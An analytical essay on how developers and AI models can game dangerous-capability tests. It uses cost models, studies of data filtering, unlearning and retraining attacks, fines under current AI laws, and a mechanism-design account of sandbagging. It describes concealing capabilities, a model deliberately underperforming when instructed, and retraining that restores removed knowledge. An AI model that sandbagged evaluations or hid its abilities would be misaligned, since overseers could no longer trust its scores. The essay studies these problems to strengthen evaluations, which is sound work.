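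For example, suppose that passing a capability test is worth $12 million to a developer. Manipulation costs $2 million and lowers the score by 0 to 10 points, with every value equally likely. Removal costs $6 million and lowers it by 10 to 20 points. If the model is 2 points above the cut-off, manipulation has an 80% chance of success and an expected profit of $7.6 million, compared with a certain $6 million from removal. If the model is 8 points above, manipulation has only a 20% chance of success and an expected profit of $0.4 million, so the developer does better with removal.

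A stricter cut-off can therefore lead to more improvement, because it moves developers from the first position to the second. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a result of this kind under some further assumptions about the applicants. A firm that expects gaming sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't, and more applicants improve if improvement doesn't take too much effort. More of the qualified applicants also manipulate, because they now fall just short. If improvement takes too much effort, nobody chooses it, however far they are from the cut-off, and the stricter cut-off only changes who manipulates.

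In their model, improvement is all or nothing, and anyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified. But training an AI model can reduce a capability only partly, and the cut-off should take account of how much it is reduced.

### A cut-off that allows for real change

Let α be the fraction of each point lost on the score that is also lost from the true capability. It is 0 for pure concealment and 1 for complete removal.

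In the running example, the danger line is at 40, and a developer will pay to lower a score by up to 12 points. The most dangerous model that can pass therefore starts 12 points above the cut-off. Training brings its score down to the cut-off but lowers its true capability by only 12α points, which leaves it 12(1 − α) points above the cut-off. To keep this model under the danger line, the designer needs

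cut-off = 40 − 12(1 − α).

With α at 0, this is the original 28. A model that starts at 45 shows what changes as α rises:

| α | Cut-off | Result for a model that starts at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | Fails, because passing would take 17 points |
| 0.5 | 34 | Passes after losing 11 points on the test, with a true capability of 39.5 |
| 1 | 40 | Passes after losing about 5 points on the test, with a true capability just under 40 |

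In the last two rows, a dangerous model becomes safe, so it is right to pass it. Under the original theorem, this would be a mistake. A single threshold still works because a model that starts out more dangerous than another never ends up safer than the other once both have trained down to the cut-off.

Both errors do harm, but overestimating α is more dangerous than underestimating it, which is a reason to assume a low α when the evidence is thin. If the designer assumes 0.5 and the true value is 0, the cut-off of 34 passes every model that starts below 46, and those that started between 40 and 46 are still as dangerous as they were before training. If the designer assumes 0 and the true value is 1, the cut-off of 28 is too strict. The developer with a model at 45 gives up because passing would cost $17 million, although $5 million of training would have made the model safe.

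The formula should also use the α of the method that the developer will actually choose. If concealment is easier than removal, the relevant α is close to 0, however well removal works. The value of α may also differ from point to point. A model might lose its first few points through narrow fitting and only the later ones through real removal. An average α would then overstate how much capability was removed from models that needed to lose only a few points.

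### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Measuring α requires changing a model's training and then trying to recover the capability. The highest values so far seem to come from models never trained on the dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left one model's training data unfiltered. For others, they first removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A list of suspect terms flagged about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest version removed every flagged document, while a milder version used a classifier to restore harmless ones in the final phase. The milder filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

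The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless. The original set was easy to exploit, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare them. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on this version, and their results on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

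The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

Restoration is still possible. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle. The benchmark's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their questions and documents, and actually dangerous material could be much harder to put together.

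A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. This matters less if the user could have found and understood the paper alone, but it means α is lower for tasks where the model mainly has to apply published text than for tasks where it has to recall information from training.

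Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Their classifier marked individual tokens, so they could remove a few medical words from a document and keep the rest. The largest model trained this way did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

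The trend with size is encouraging, but both studies used models far smaller than the ones companies now release, and neither tested long practical tasks. The results may not carry over to other kinds of danger either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with general tendencies such as toxicity, which other researchers had less success filtering out. Breaking into computer systems and automating AI research draw heavily on ordinary programming skill, so it's hard to see which documents a developer could leave out to remove these abilities without also making the model worse at programming.

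### Deleting a capability after training

Filtering is of little use to a developer whose finished model has failed, unless the developer is willing to train a new one. The obvious alternative is unlearning, which is further training meant to delete a capability from an existing model.

Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method from 2024. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted topics towards a random pattern and is meant to leave its activity on other topics unchanged. They then trained all the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the RMU model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the token-filtered model and about two thirds as many as the document-filtered model.

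Before this retraining, the RMU model had done substantially worse on medical text than the filtered models. Its knowledge was nevertheless the easiest to restore, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that it had lost the most. A lower score can therefore go with a lower α. The gap between RMU and filtering also widened as the models grew. But RMU is only one method, and newer ones may resist retraining better.

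O'Brien and colleagues saw the same weakness in circuit breaking, another method applied after the main training. It scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It performed about as well as filtering on ordinary test questions and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The same training made no difference to the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability itself in place.

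Teaching the models falsehoods did not help much either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers guess that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking made models resist answering even when the prompt contained the relevant summary, which filtering alone could not achieve. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

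### Hosted models and open weights

The circuit-breaking results show that α depends on the user's access as well as on the training. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users can normally only send it prompts. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model. They can then recover a capability that takes a few hundred steps of training to bring out and that users of the hosted model can't reach with prompts.

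Suppose training lowers a model's score from 45 to 34, and users of the hosted version get it back up to 36. For them, nine of the eleven points are really gone, so α is about 0.8 and the right cut-off is just under 38. If the weights are public, someone might retrain the model and reach 44. Then only one point is gone, α is about 0.1, and the cut-off should be about 29.

The two studies suggest roughly the following values:

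| Response | α for a hosted model | α for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | High, but lower if users can supply the missing text | High, until someone gathers enough data and retrains the model |
| Unlearning or circuit breaking | Fairly high, if prompts don't bring the capability back | Low |
| Filter around an unchanged model | Depends on how easily users get past it | Zero |

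A designer could therefore publish one cut-off for hosted models and a stricter one for open weights. A developer that passed the hosted cut-off and later wanted to publish the weights would have to pass the stricter one. Theft of the weights is harder to handle, because the model then has the lower α without anyone making a new decision. If theft is a serious possibility, the cut-off for hosted models should be closer to the one for open weights.

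Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models on their own data. If a safeguard is as fragile as circuit breaking was in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, a customer could accidentally undo it by training the model on unrelated documents.

### Practice for the test

Most of the evidence on narrow fitting comes from ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

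The newer models' higher scores could have come from greater capability or from more practice at this kind of task. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. Afterwards, the gap between older and newer models on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

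The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by giving practice to only some of the older models. The practised models moved ahead by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared when all the models then had the same further practice. Memorised answers don't seem to be the main explanation, because newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

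Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this practice as cheating, and they distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves. On a dangerous-capability test, though, a developer has the opposite incentive. It benefits if its model is unfamiliar with the test, and it can achieve this without suppressing anything. If lack of practice lowers a model's score by 19 points, a 12-point margin in the cut-off is too small, even if the developer has made no effort to game the test.

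Later studies support the idea that unfamiliarity can hide ability. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 once every model had been trained for each benchmark. Many of the models' apparent strengths and weaknesses therefore came from differences in preparation. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks did not test dangerous capabilities.

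Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reached a similar conclusion with much less practice material. Their method starts with one question whose answer is known. The model then trains on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. To check that this did not merely fit the model to those questions, they trained on one half of a benchmark and tested on the other, and got nearly the same results.

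Researchers applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in the published results, but almost none of this lead remained after every model had been trained for the test. On a test of clinical diagnosis, models that had done badly before this training reached an accuracy comparable to that of doctors.

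The exception was models trained on a stronger model's outputs, which kept a consistent lead even after the others had been trained for the test. Some training after the main phase therefore does change what a model can do, so not every change in a score is narrow fitting.

For narrow fitting, α is probably close to 0, because the capability is still there and can take very little to bring out. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models used a large collection of specialised text and still met resistance, whereas Wang and Heckel needed only one answered question and the test itself. A user of a hosted model may not need even that, because people who want help with a dangerous task will describe it in their own words rather than in the test's format.

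## What training to pass costs

The cut-off of 28 in the running example is based on the assumption that each one-point reduction in the score costs the developer $1 million. At that price, retraining a very dangerous model costs more than passing is worth. But much of the work in a training run may be the same whether the score has to fall by 3 points or by 30.

### One price for any reduction

Suppose a developer pays a fixed cost k to lower a model's score by any amount. If k is $5 million, a developer whose model would fail can spend $5 million to gain $12 million, whether the model scores 41 or 95, so every model passes. Lowering the cut-off from 40 to 28 only makes the developers of safe models that score between 28 and 40 pay $5 million as well.

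The designer can then only accept every model or reject every model. The better choice depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do, neither of which affected the margin in the original calculation. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, rejecting everything holds back 95 safe models to stop 5 dangerous ones. This is worth doing if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

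If k is $15 million, nobody trains to pass, because doing so costs more than it brings in. Scores then equal true capabilities, so the cut-off should be at the danger line of 40, since any margin would only cause safe models to fail.

The right rule therefore changes abruptly when k reaches the value of passing. A designer who estimates k at $13 million when it is really $11 million will put the cut-off at 40 and pass every model. If the cost were $1 million per point, a $2 million error in the value of passing would move the margin by only 2 points.

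A single case may not show which kind of cost the designer faces. If a developer spends $5 million to bring a model's score from 45 to 40, the price could be $1 million a point or $5 million for any reduction. The cut-off should be 28 if the price is per point, but a cut-off of 28 stops nobody if the price is flat.

A fixed cost isn't separable in Hardt and colleagues' sense. If each score has its own cost, going from 45 to 35 and then to 28 costs as much as going straight to 28. With a fixed cost, the two steps cost twice as much as the single one.

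### A fixed cost plus a cost per point

A more realistic cost has both parts, k for any training at all and m for each point. A developer will lower a score by d points if k + md is less than the value of passing, so

margin = (value of passing − k) ÷ m.

With k at $5 million and m at $1 million, the margin is 7 points and the cut-off is 33. The fixed part helps the designer, because it uses up some of what the developer would have spent on points:

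| Cost per point | Cut-off with no fixed cost | Cut-off with a fixed cost of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 34 | 36.5 |
| $1 million | 28 | 33 |
| $500,000 | 16 | 26 |
| $250,000 | None | 12 |
| $175,000 | None | 0 |
| $100,000 | None | None |

If a point costs less than $175,000, no cut-off on the scale works, even with the fixed cost. The minimum cost per point may be higher in practice. If the score is the percentage of right answers on questions with four options, models that answer at random will score about 25, and a lower cut-off would fail them. For a cut-off of 25 or above to work, a point would have to cost at least about $467,000.

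The fixed cost also means that fewer safe models need retraining. At a cut-off of 33 and $1 million a point, only those scoring between 33 and 40 do, compared with those between 28 and 40 before. But a developer whose model is one point too high now pays $6 million. If safe models' scores are spread evenly, the average cost per safe model falls from $1.8 million to about $1.5 million.

The cost per point could also rise as the score falls, for example because developers make the easiest changes first. Suppose lowering a score by d points costs d²/12 million dollars. Twelve points still cost $12 million, so the cut-off is still 28. But if passing turns out to be worth $20 million, developers will pay to lower their scores by about 15.5 points, compared with 20 at a constant $1 million a point. A designer who is unsure what passing is worth would therefore prefer costs that rise steeply.

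### When passing is worth more to the most dangerous models

So far, we have assumed that passing is worth $12 million to every developer. But a model that is better at dangerous tasks is often better at useful ones too, and would bring in more money. Some of the savings from passing, such as lower monitoring costs, also grow with use.

Suppose passing is worth $300,000 for each point of true capability, or $12 million at the danger line of 40. If lowering the score costs $1 million a point, with no fixed cost, the cut-off of 28 still works. A developer with a model at 40 would have to spend $12 million to gain $12 million, and one with a model at 60 would have to spend $32 million to gain $18 million. Each extra point of capability adds $1 million to the cost and $300,000 to the gain, so only the value of passing at the danger line matters for setting the cut-off.

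If lowering a model's score by one point costs $250,000, each extra point of capability adds more to the gain from passing than to the cost. With a cut-off of 10, a developer with a model at 40 spends $7.5 million to gain $12 million, while a developer with a model at 100 spends $22.5 million to gain $30 million and makes a larger profit. Every model passes at every cut-off on the scale. When passing was worth $12 million to every developer, a cut-off of 0 would have stopped the models above 48.

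A large fixed cost may not solve the problem either. If lowering a score costs $15 million regardless of distance, a cut-off at the danger line gives these results:

| True capability | Value of passing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (safe) | $9 million | Passes at no cost |
| 45 (dangerous) | $13.5 million | Fails |
| 49 (dangerous) | $14.7 million | Fails |
| 60 (dangerous) | $18 million | Passes after spending $15 million |
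| 90 (dangerous) | $27 million | Passes after spending $15 million |

The rule stops moderately dangerous models and releases the most dangerous ones. A lower cut-off would not stop any model above 50, because a reduction of any size costs the same.

The threshold theorem fails here because its proof assumes that passing is worth the same to every applicant. Under that assumption, the applicants who pass are those with the highest c₁, the value of their original data. If passing is instead worth V(x) to an applicant who starts at x, the applicants who pass are those with the highest c₁(x) + V(x). On a capability test, c₁ falls as danger rises. If V rises faster than c₁ falls, the most dangerous models are the first to pass.

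V might also fall at the top of the scale. A developer that releases a very dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers if someone uses it in an attack. This would discourage developers from releasing such models, but only if they expect to bear a large share of the harm.

### What the developer would be paying for

Computation for a short training run is cheap. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour attempt to restore a model's knowledge of biology on two chips would cost $170. A run of the same length on a model 100 times larger would cost roughly $17,000. Training that lowers a score uses computation in the same way as training that restores an ability, so a fixed cost of $5 million would have to come mostly from staff, data and repeated testing.

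Much of that work is the same for a small reduction as for a large one. Staff have to choose a method, prepare the training data and check that the model still works. If a release would bring in $2 million a week and retraining and retesting take two weeks, the delay also adds $4 million to k, wherever the model started.

The fixed cost of filtering depends heavily on when the developer decides to do it. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' milder one takes less than 1% of the training computation, so using it from the start would add less than $1 million to the cost of a $100 million model. Once the model is finished, the developer would have to pay for most of the training again. A developer that plans ahead can therefore afford to remove the capability, while one that finds out late that its model will fail has a reason to look for a way to conceal the capability.

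Of the losses from training to pass, lost useful performance is the most likely to grow the further a model starts above the cut-off. This loss seems small for weapons-related biology but could be large for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. A developer that removes enough hacking ability to lower its model's score from 60 to 28 would probably lose more paying customers than one whose model starts at 45. But a developer that conceals the ability only during tests keeps the useful performance and can still sell it afterwards.

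The evidence so far is mixed on whether capabilities are harder to suppress in more capable models. Filtering had a greater effect on Rathi and Radford's larger models, which suggests that removing capabilities this way doesn't get harder as models grow, though even their largest model was small. As for concealment, Astra underperformed when OpenAI told it to. An outside evaluator would notice such an instruction, but the result suggests that a capable model needs little training to underperform.

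These experiments compared safeguards or tested for sandbagging, so they don't show how much a developer must spend or sacrifice to lower a score by each point. An evaluation designer could measure this by training copies of a model down to several target scores and recording the computation, staff time and loss of performance on ordinary tasks for each. Repeating this with a more capable model would show whether these increase with the starting score. The designer should test removing a capability and hiding it separately, because developers will use whichever is less burdensome.

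Suppose removing a dangerous capability costs $1 million a point and concealing it costs $5 million, however large the reduction in score. With a cut-off of 40, a developer with a model at 43 chooses removal, which costs $3 million and makes the model safer. A developer with a model at 60 would pay $20 million for removal, so it chooses concealment, and the model's true capability stays at 60. This is the reverse of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's result, in which applicants close to the threshold manipulate. The results differ because manipulation has only a limited effect in their setting, while concealment here works at any distance from the cut-off.

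### What fines add

A designer can also raise the cost of gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* describes a version of the problem in which the designer chooses the rule and the cost function together, and is penalized for changing the cost. For capability tests, the obvious way to raise the cost is to fine developers caught gaming them.

If training to pass costs a developer $5 million (k) and passing is worth $12 million, the developer gains $7 million by doing it. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be $70 million for the expected fine to cancel this gain. The required fine is $14 million at a 50% chance and $700 million at 1%. These figures assume that the developer cares only about the average outcome and keeps the benefit of passing even if it gets caught.

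The laws now in place or about to take effect differ greatly in what they allow:

- The European Commission's *Article 101*, which contains the AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.
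- New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one from January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026).

Both American ceilings used to be higher. An analysis by the California Assembly lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces an earlier text of the RAISE Act with a $10 million ceiling.

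In the running example, with a euro treated as a dollar, these maximum fines would require the following chances of detection:

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | About 1.2% |
| AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | About 47% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | Not enough even at 100% |

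For a single violation, only the European fine could deter this developer. State penalties could add up if a court counted many separate violations, but it would take 70 at $1 million each to reach $70 million. The table also assumes the maximum penalty in each case, although the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, and both state laws tie the amount to severity. The chance of a penalty is also lower than the chance of discovery, because the authority has to prove its case.

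The state laws don't directly prohibit training a model to score low. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which could protect a developer that sincerely tried to remove a capability but succeeded only in hiding it. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

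The European law goes further, because the Commission can fine a developer for negligence as well as intent. It can also fine developers that supply misleading information or refuse access to a model for evaluation. These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

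Courts can also take away what a company gained. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on an older consumer-protection law. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and any profits from the alleged violations (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety, but does not accuse OpenAI of lowering test scores. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

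If a developer in the running example had to give up the $12 million whenever it got caught, the necessary fine at a 10% chance of detection would fall from $70 million to $58 million. Giving up the profit would be enough by itself only if the chance of detection were above about 58%. If the developer kept its profit and the fine were $2,500 per violation, the state would have to prove 28,000 violations to reach $70 million.

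A fine that is too small to deter everyone may still be useful, depending on the other costs. The expected fine effectively adds to the fixed cost, k. If training costs $1 million per point plus a fixed $5 million, a 10% chance of a $30 million fine adds $3 million to the expected cost. The margin then shrinks from 7 points to 4, and the designer can raise the cut-off from 33 to 36. But if there is no cost per point, the same fine raises the total cost to only $8 million, and every model still passes.

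If passing is worth more for the most dangerous models, the fine also has to rise with danger. If passing is worth $300,000 per point of capability, with a 10% chance of detection and a fixed cost of $5 million, a fine of $70 million is enough at the danger line, but a model with a capability of 100 requires a fine of $250 million. The maximum fine in Europe rises with a company's turnover, which should partly track what passing is worth to the company. The maximum fines in California and New York are the same for every company they cover.

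### Setting a cut-off with uncertain costs

A designer with only rough estimates of these costs can make large errors. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that if the assumed cost is even slightly wrong, a rule that would be perfect under that assumption might do no better than chance. This is a worst case, in which many applicants start close to the boundary. It could be relevant to AI if several companies release similarly capable models at about the same time.

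The paper also finds that even for more ordinary populations, small errors about the cheapest kinds of change can have a large effect. The margin formula divides by the cost per point, so the same dollar error changes the margin more when that cost is low. Suppose the fixed cost is $5 million and the designer overestimates the cost per point by $100,000. If the estimate is $1 million, the designer leaves a margin of 7 points instead of the 7.8 needed. If the estimate is $250,000, the designer leaves 28 points instead of about 47.

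*Strategic Classification Made Practical* suggests considering a range of plausible costs and choosing the rule whose worst result within that range is least bad. Suppose each point costs between $500,000 and $2 million, in addition to the $5 million. The correct cut-off is 26 if a point costs $500,000 and 36.5 if it costs $2 million. If models are spread evenly and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the designer should choose 31.25, which is wrong by at most 5.25 points in either direction. If passing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as failing a safe one, the cut-off should be about 27.

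This works only if the range excludes the worst possibilities. If it is also plausible that any reduction costs a flat $5 million, every cut-off on the scale could let every model pass, and a designer who prepares for the worst must again either accept or reject every model.

### Learning the cost from many applicants

The designer could instead start with a guess and learn from how applicants respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a designer who knows neither the applicants' original data nor each applicant's cost of changing it. Applicants arrive one at a time, and for each one the designer publishes a rule, sees the data submitted in response and then learns the applicant's true label. The model assumes that only undeserving applicants change their data, just as spammers adapt to a spam filter while ordinary senders write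 as usual.

The designer makes small random changes to the rule and measures the loss from each version. Over many applicants, this shows which direction of change improves the rule. Deserving applicants provide more information because their data stay the same under any rule, so the designer can work out the best direction from a single case.

Dong and colleagues measure how much more the designer loses in total than they would have lost with the best single rule in hindsight, taking into account that applicants would have responded differently to that rule. If a constant share of the applicants is strategic, the upper bound on this extra loss grows as n^(3/4), where n is the number of applicants, so the bound per applicant shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving the bound per applicant takes 16 times as many applicants, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. If nobody were strategic,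 4 times and 100 times as many would be enough.

An email service can collect 10,000 examples quickly. But METR's survey listed only twelve developers with published safety policies. If each submitted four models a year, collecting 10,000 submissions would take more than 200 years. The designer would also learn partly by mistakenly passing dangerous models. Such mistakes are tolerable with spam, because each one means a single unwanted message that the recipient can report. A model's concealed capability, however, might become known only after someone has used it to do harm.

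The guarantee also requires costs that rise more than proportionally with distance, such as the squared distance. This rules out a fixed cost or a constant cost per point. In Dong and colleagues' model, applicants benefit from every further improvement in their score, so with a constant cost per point they would either change nothing or keep going without limit. A developer facing a pass/fail test wouldn't keep going without limit, because it has no reason to go below the cut-off, but the guarantee doesn't cover such a test.

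The approach would be better suited to companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models and that automatically check each result. A large company could check thousands of these models, and it could withdraw one it had passed by mistake, which isn't possible once someone has published a model's weights.

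## What a score can show when capability can be hidden but not faked

Every cut-off so far has relied on the developer losing something when its model scores low, because that loss stops the developer from lowering the score further. If the developer loses nothing, it is unclear what a score can show at all.

A model that can plan a virus experiment can deliberately answer as badly as one that can't, but the weaker model can give the right answers only by luck or because it saw them in training. Luck matters little on a long test. Each of OpenAI's 322 virology questions has at least four statements to judge, so a model picking statements at random would get at most about one question in 16 right, far below the 31% cut-off.

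If a model can hide capability but not fake it, a high score shows that it has at least that much capability, but a low score shows little about how much more it has. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testing can establish lower bounds, but not upper bounds, on the capabilities of strategic AI systems that can recognise a test. This is a problem for a rule that releases low-scoring models, because such a rule needs an upper bound.

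### Why free imitation defeats every pass/fail rule

Suppose a model can freely produce any score up to its true capability. Any rule that passes a safe model passes it at a score below the danger line, and every dangerous model can produce that score too.

Any rule based on the score alone must therefore either fail every safe model or let every dangerous model pass. The proof also covers rules that aren't cut-offs, so passing only scores between 10 and 20 would not help. Adding more tests wouldn't help either if a dangerous model can copy a safe model's whole set of results. If the rule gives each score a chance of passing, a dangerous model can copy whichever safe model has the best chance. The flat $5 million cost of training to pass had the same effect as free imitation, because passing was worth $12 million.

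*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in college admissions. Applicants may take the SAT, the ACT or both, and can leave out a bad score but can't invent a good one. In one example, the college would like to accept people who submit only a high ACT score. But so many applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score could then leave out the SAT that the college does better to reject everyone who submits only a high ACT score. Applicants have no reason to withhold scores if anyone who could pass for another applicant by doing so always gets at least as good a decision as that applicant. On a capability test, dangerous models can pass for safe ones by hiding what they can do, so this would mean treating dangerous models at least as well as safe ones.

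If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who did not report both scores. This approach would not work for a capability test, because safe models also fail to answer the hard questions.

The problem disappears when success earns the reward, but dangerous-capability tests reward failure. *Optimal Adaptive Testing* analyses a tester who chooses questions for someone who can always fail on purpose. The tester can learn from a single question only if answering it correctly raises the chance of passing.

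### Permissions for an AI of unknown capability

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build one-sided imitation into a general theory of how to control an AI system. The designer doesn't know what the AI can do or what it prefers. The AI's type describes the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and the information it will receive. The theory also works if preferences are only a compact way to describe consistent behaviour.

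The game has three steps:

1. The AI makes a report about its type. This can be an evaluation score or anything else that the designer observes before deployment.
2. The designer responds according to a rule that it committed to in advance. The response can be a set of rewards or a set of permitted actions.
3. The AI receives its private information and acts.

One type can claim to be another if it can pass every test that the other can pass. So if A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, then A can claim to be C. The designer has to prevent an AI from underperforming on the test and then using the resulting permissions in ways that a weaker AI could not. Bergemann and colleagues prove that anything the designer can achieve with some rule, it can also achieve with one under which the AI reports truthfully and then does what the designer recommends. They therefore only need to search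 among rules of this kind.

They apply this to sandbagging with a simple example. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI learns θ, but the designer doesn't. The designer wants the AI to choose exactly θ and loses the square of any difference, while the AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. An AI of capability c can take any action up to c. The designer's only tool is a cap, the highest action it permits, which could represent a spending limit or access to tools. The AI takes the lowest of θ + b, c and the cap.

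If the designer knows the bias b, the best cap is 1 − b. A cap holds the AI back whenever θ is above the cap minus b, and in all those cases the AI's action equals the cap. The best single action for a range of θ is the average of that range. With a cap of 1 − b, the range runs from 1 − 2b to 1, so its average equals the cap. An AI that can't reach 1 − b needs no cap, so the ideal limit is the lower of c and 1 − b.

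But the designer has to infer the capability from the score. If a lower score comes with a higher cap, a more capable AI will underperform to get it. A schedule that elicits truthful scores must therefore never lower the cap as the score rises, so that an AI gains nothing by underperforming.

### When more capable systems are also more biased

One of Bergemann and colleagues' illustrations uses the bias b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1, which rises with capability:

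| Capability | Bias | Ideal cap | Cap under one common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the designer published the ideal caps, an AI with a capability of 1 would score 0.8 and get a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.70. The designer wants to restrict the strongest systems most, but the best a truthful schedule can do is give them all the same cap. The last column assumes that capabilities are spread evenly up to 1, which puts the best common cap at about 0.75. An AI with a capability of 0.6 can't reach that cap, so the cap doesn't affect it.

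The harm in this example is small. With an AI of capability 1, the designer's expected loss is 0.054 under the ideal cap, about 0.056 if the AI scores 0.8, and 0.072 with no cap. Most of the benefit comes from having a cap, even one that ignores the score.

Bergemann and colleagues' Proposition 3 covers both directions:

- If bias falls as capability rises, the designer does as well as if it knew every AI's capability. With a bias of 0.5 − 0.4c, for instance, the ideal cap is 0.80 at a capability of 0.8 and 0.90 at 1. The stronger AI has no reason to hide its strength, and the weaker one can't fake it.
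- If bias rises with capability, evaluation adds nothing to what the designer could achieve with a single common cap.

The bias could also be highest at intermediate capabilities. In that case, the designer sets one cap for all systems in a middle group and a higher cap for very capable systems, which can prove their capability by passing harder tests.

These results assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which nobody has established for real AI systems. They also cover only upper limits on actions. Bergemann and colleagues note that more complicated sets of permitted actions can sometimes do better, though in their simulations upper limits come close to the best.

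### From the AI to its developer

In this theory, the AI chooses its own score. In the running example, the developer does, by training the model.

The argument for a rising schedule still applies, because it requires only that whoever picks the score can lower it freely and wants more permission. Bergemann and colleagues treat the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as rules that set permissions according to a score. These policies place the fewest restrictions on the models with the lowest measured capabilities, so permissions shrink as the score rises, which is the opposite of what the argument calls for. A developer that can freely lower its scores and cares only about permissions will not report truthfully under these policies.

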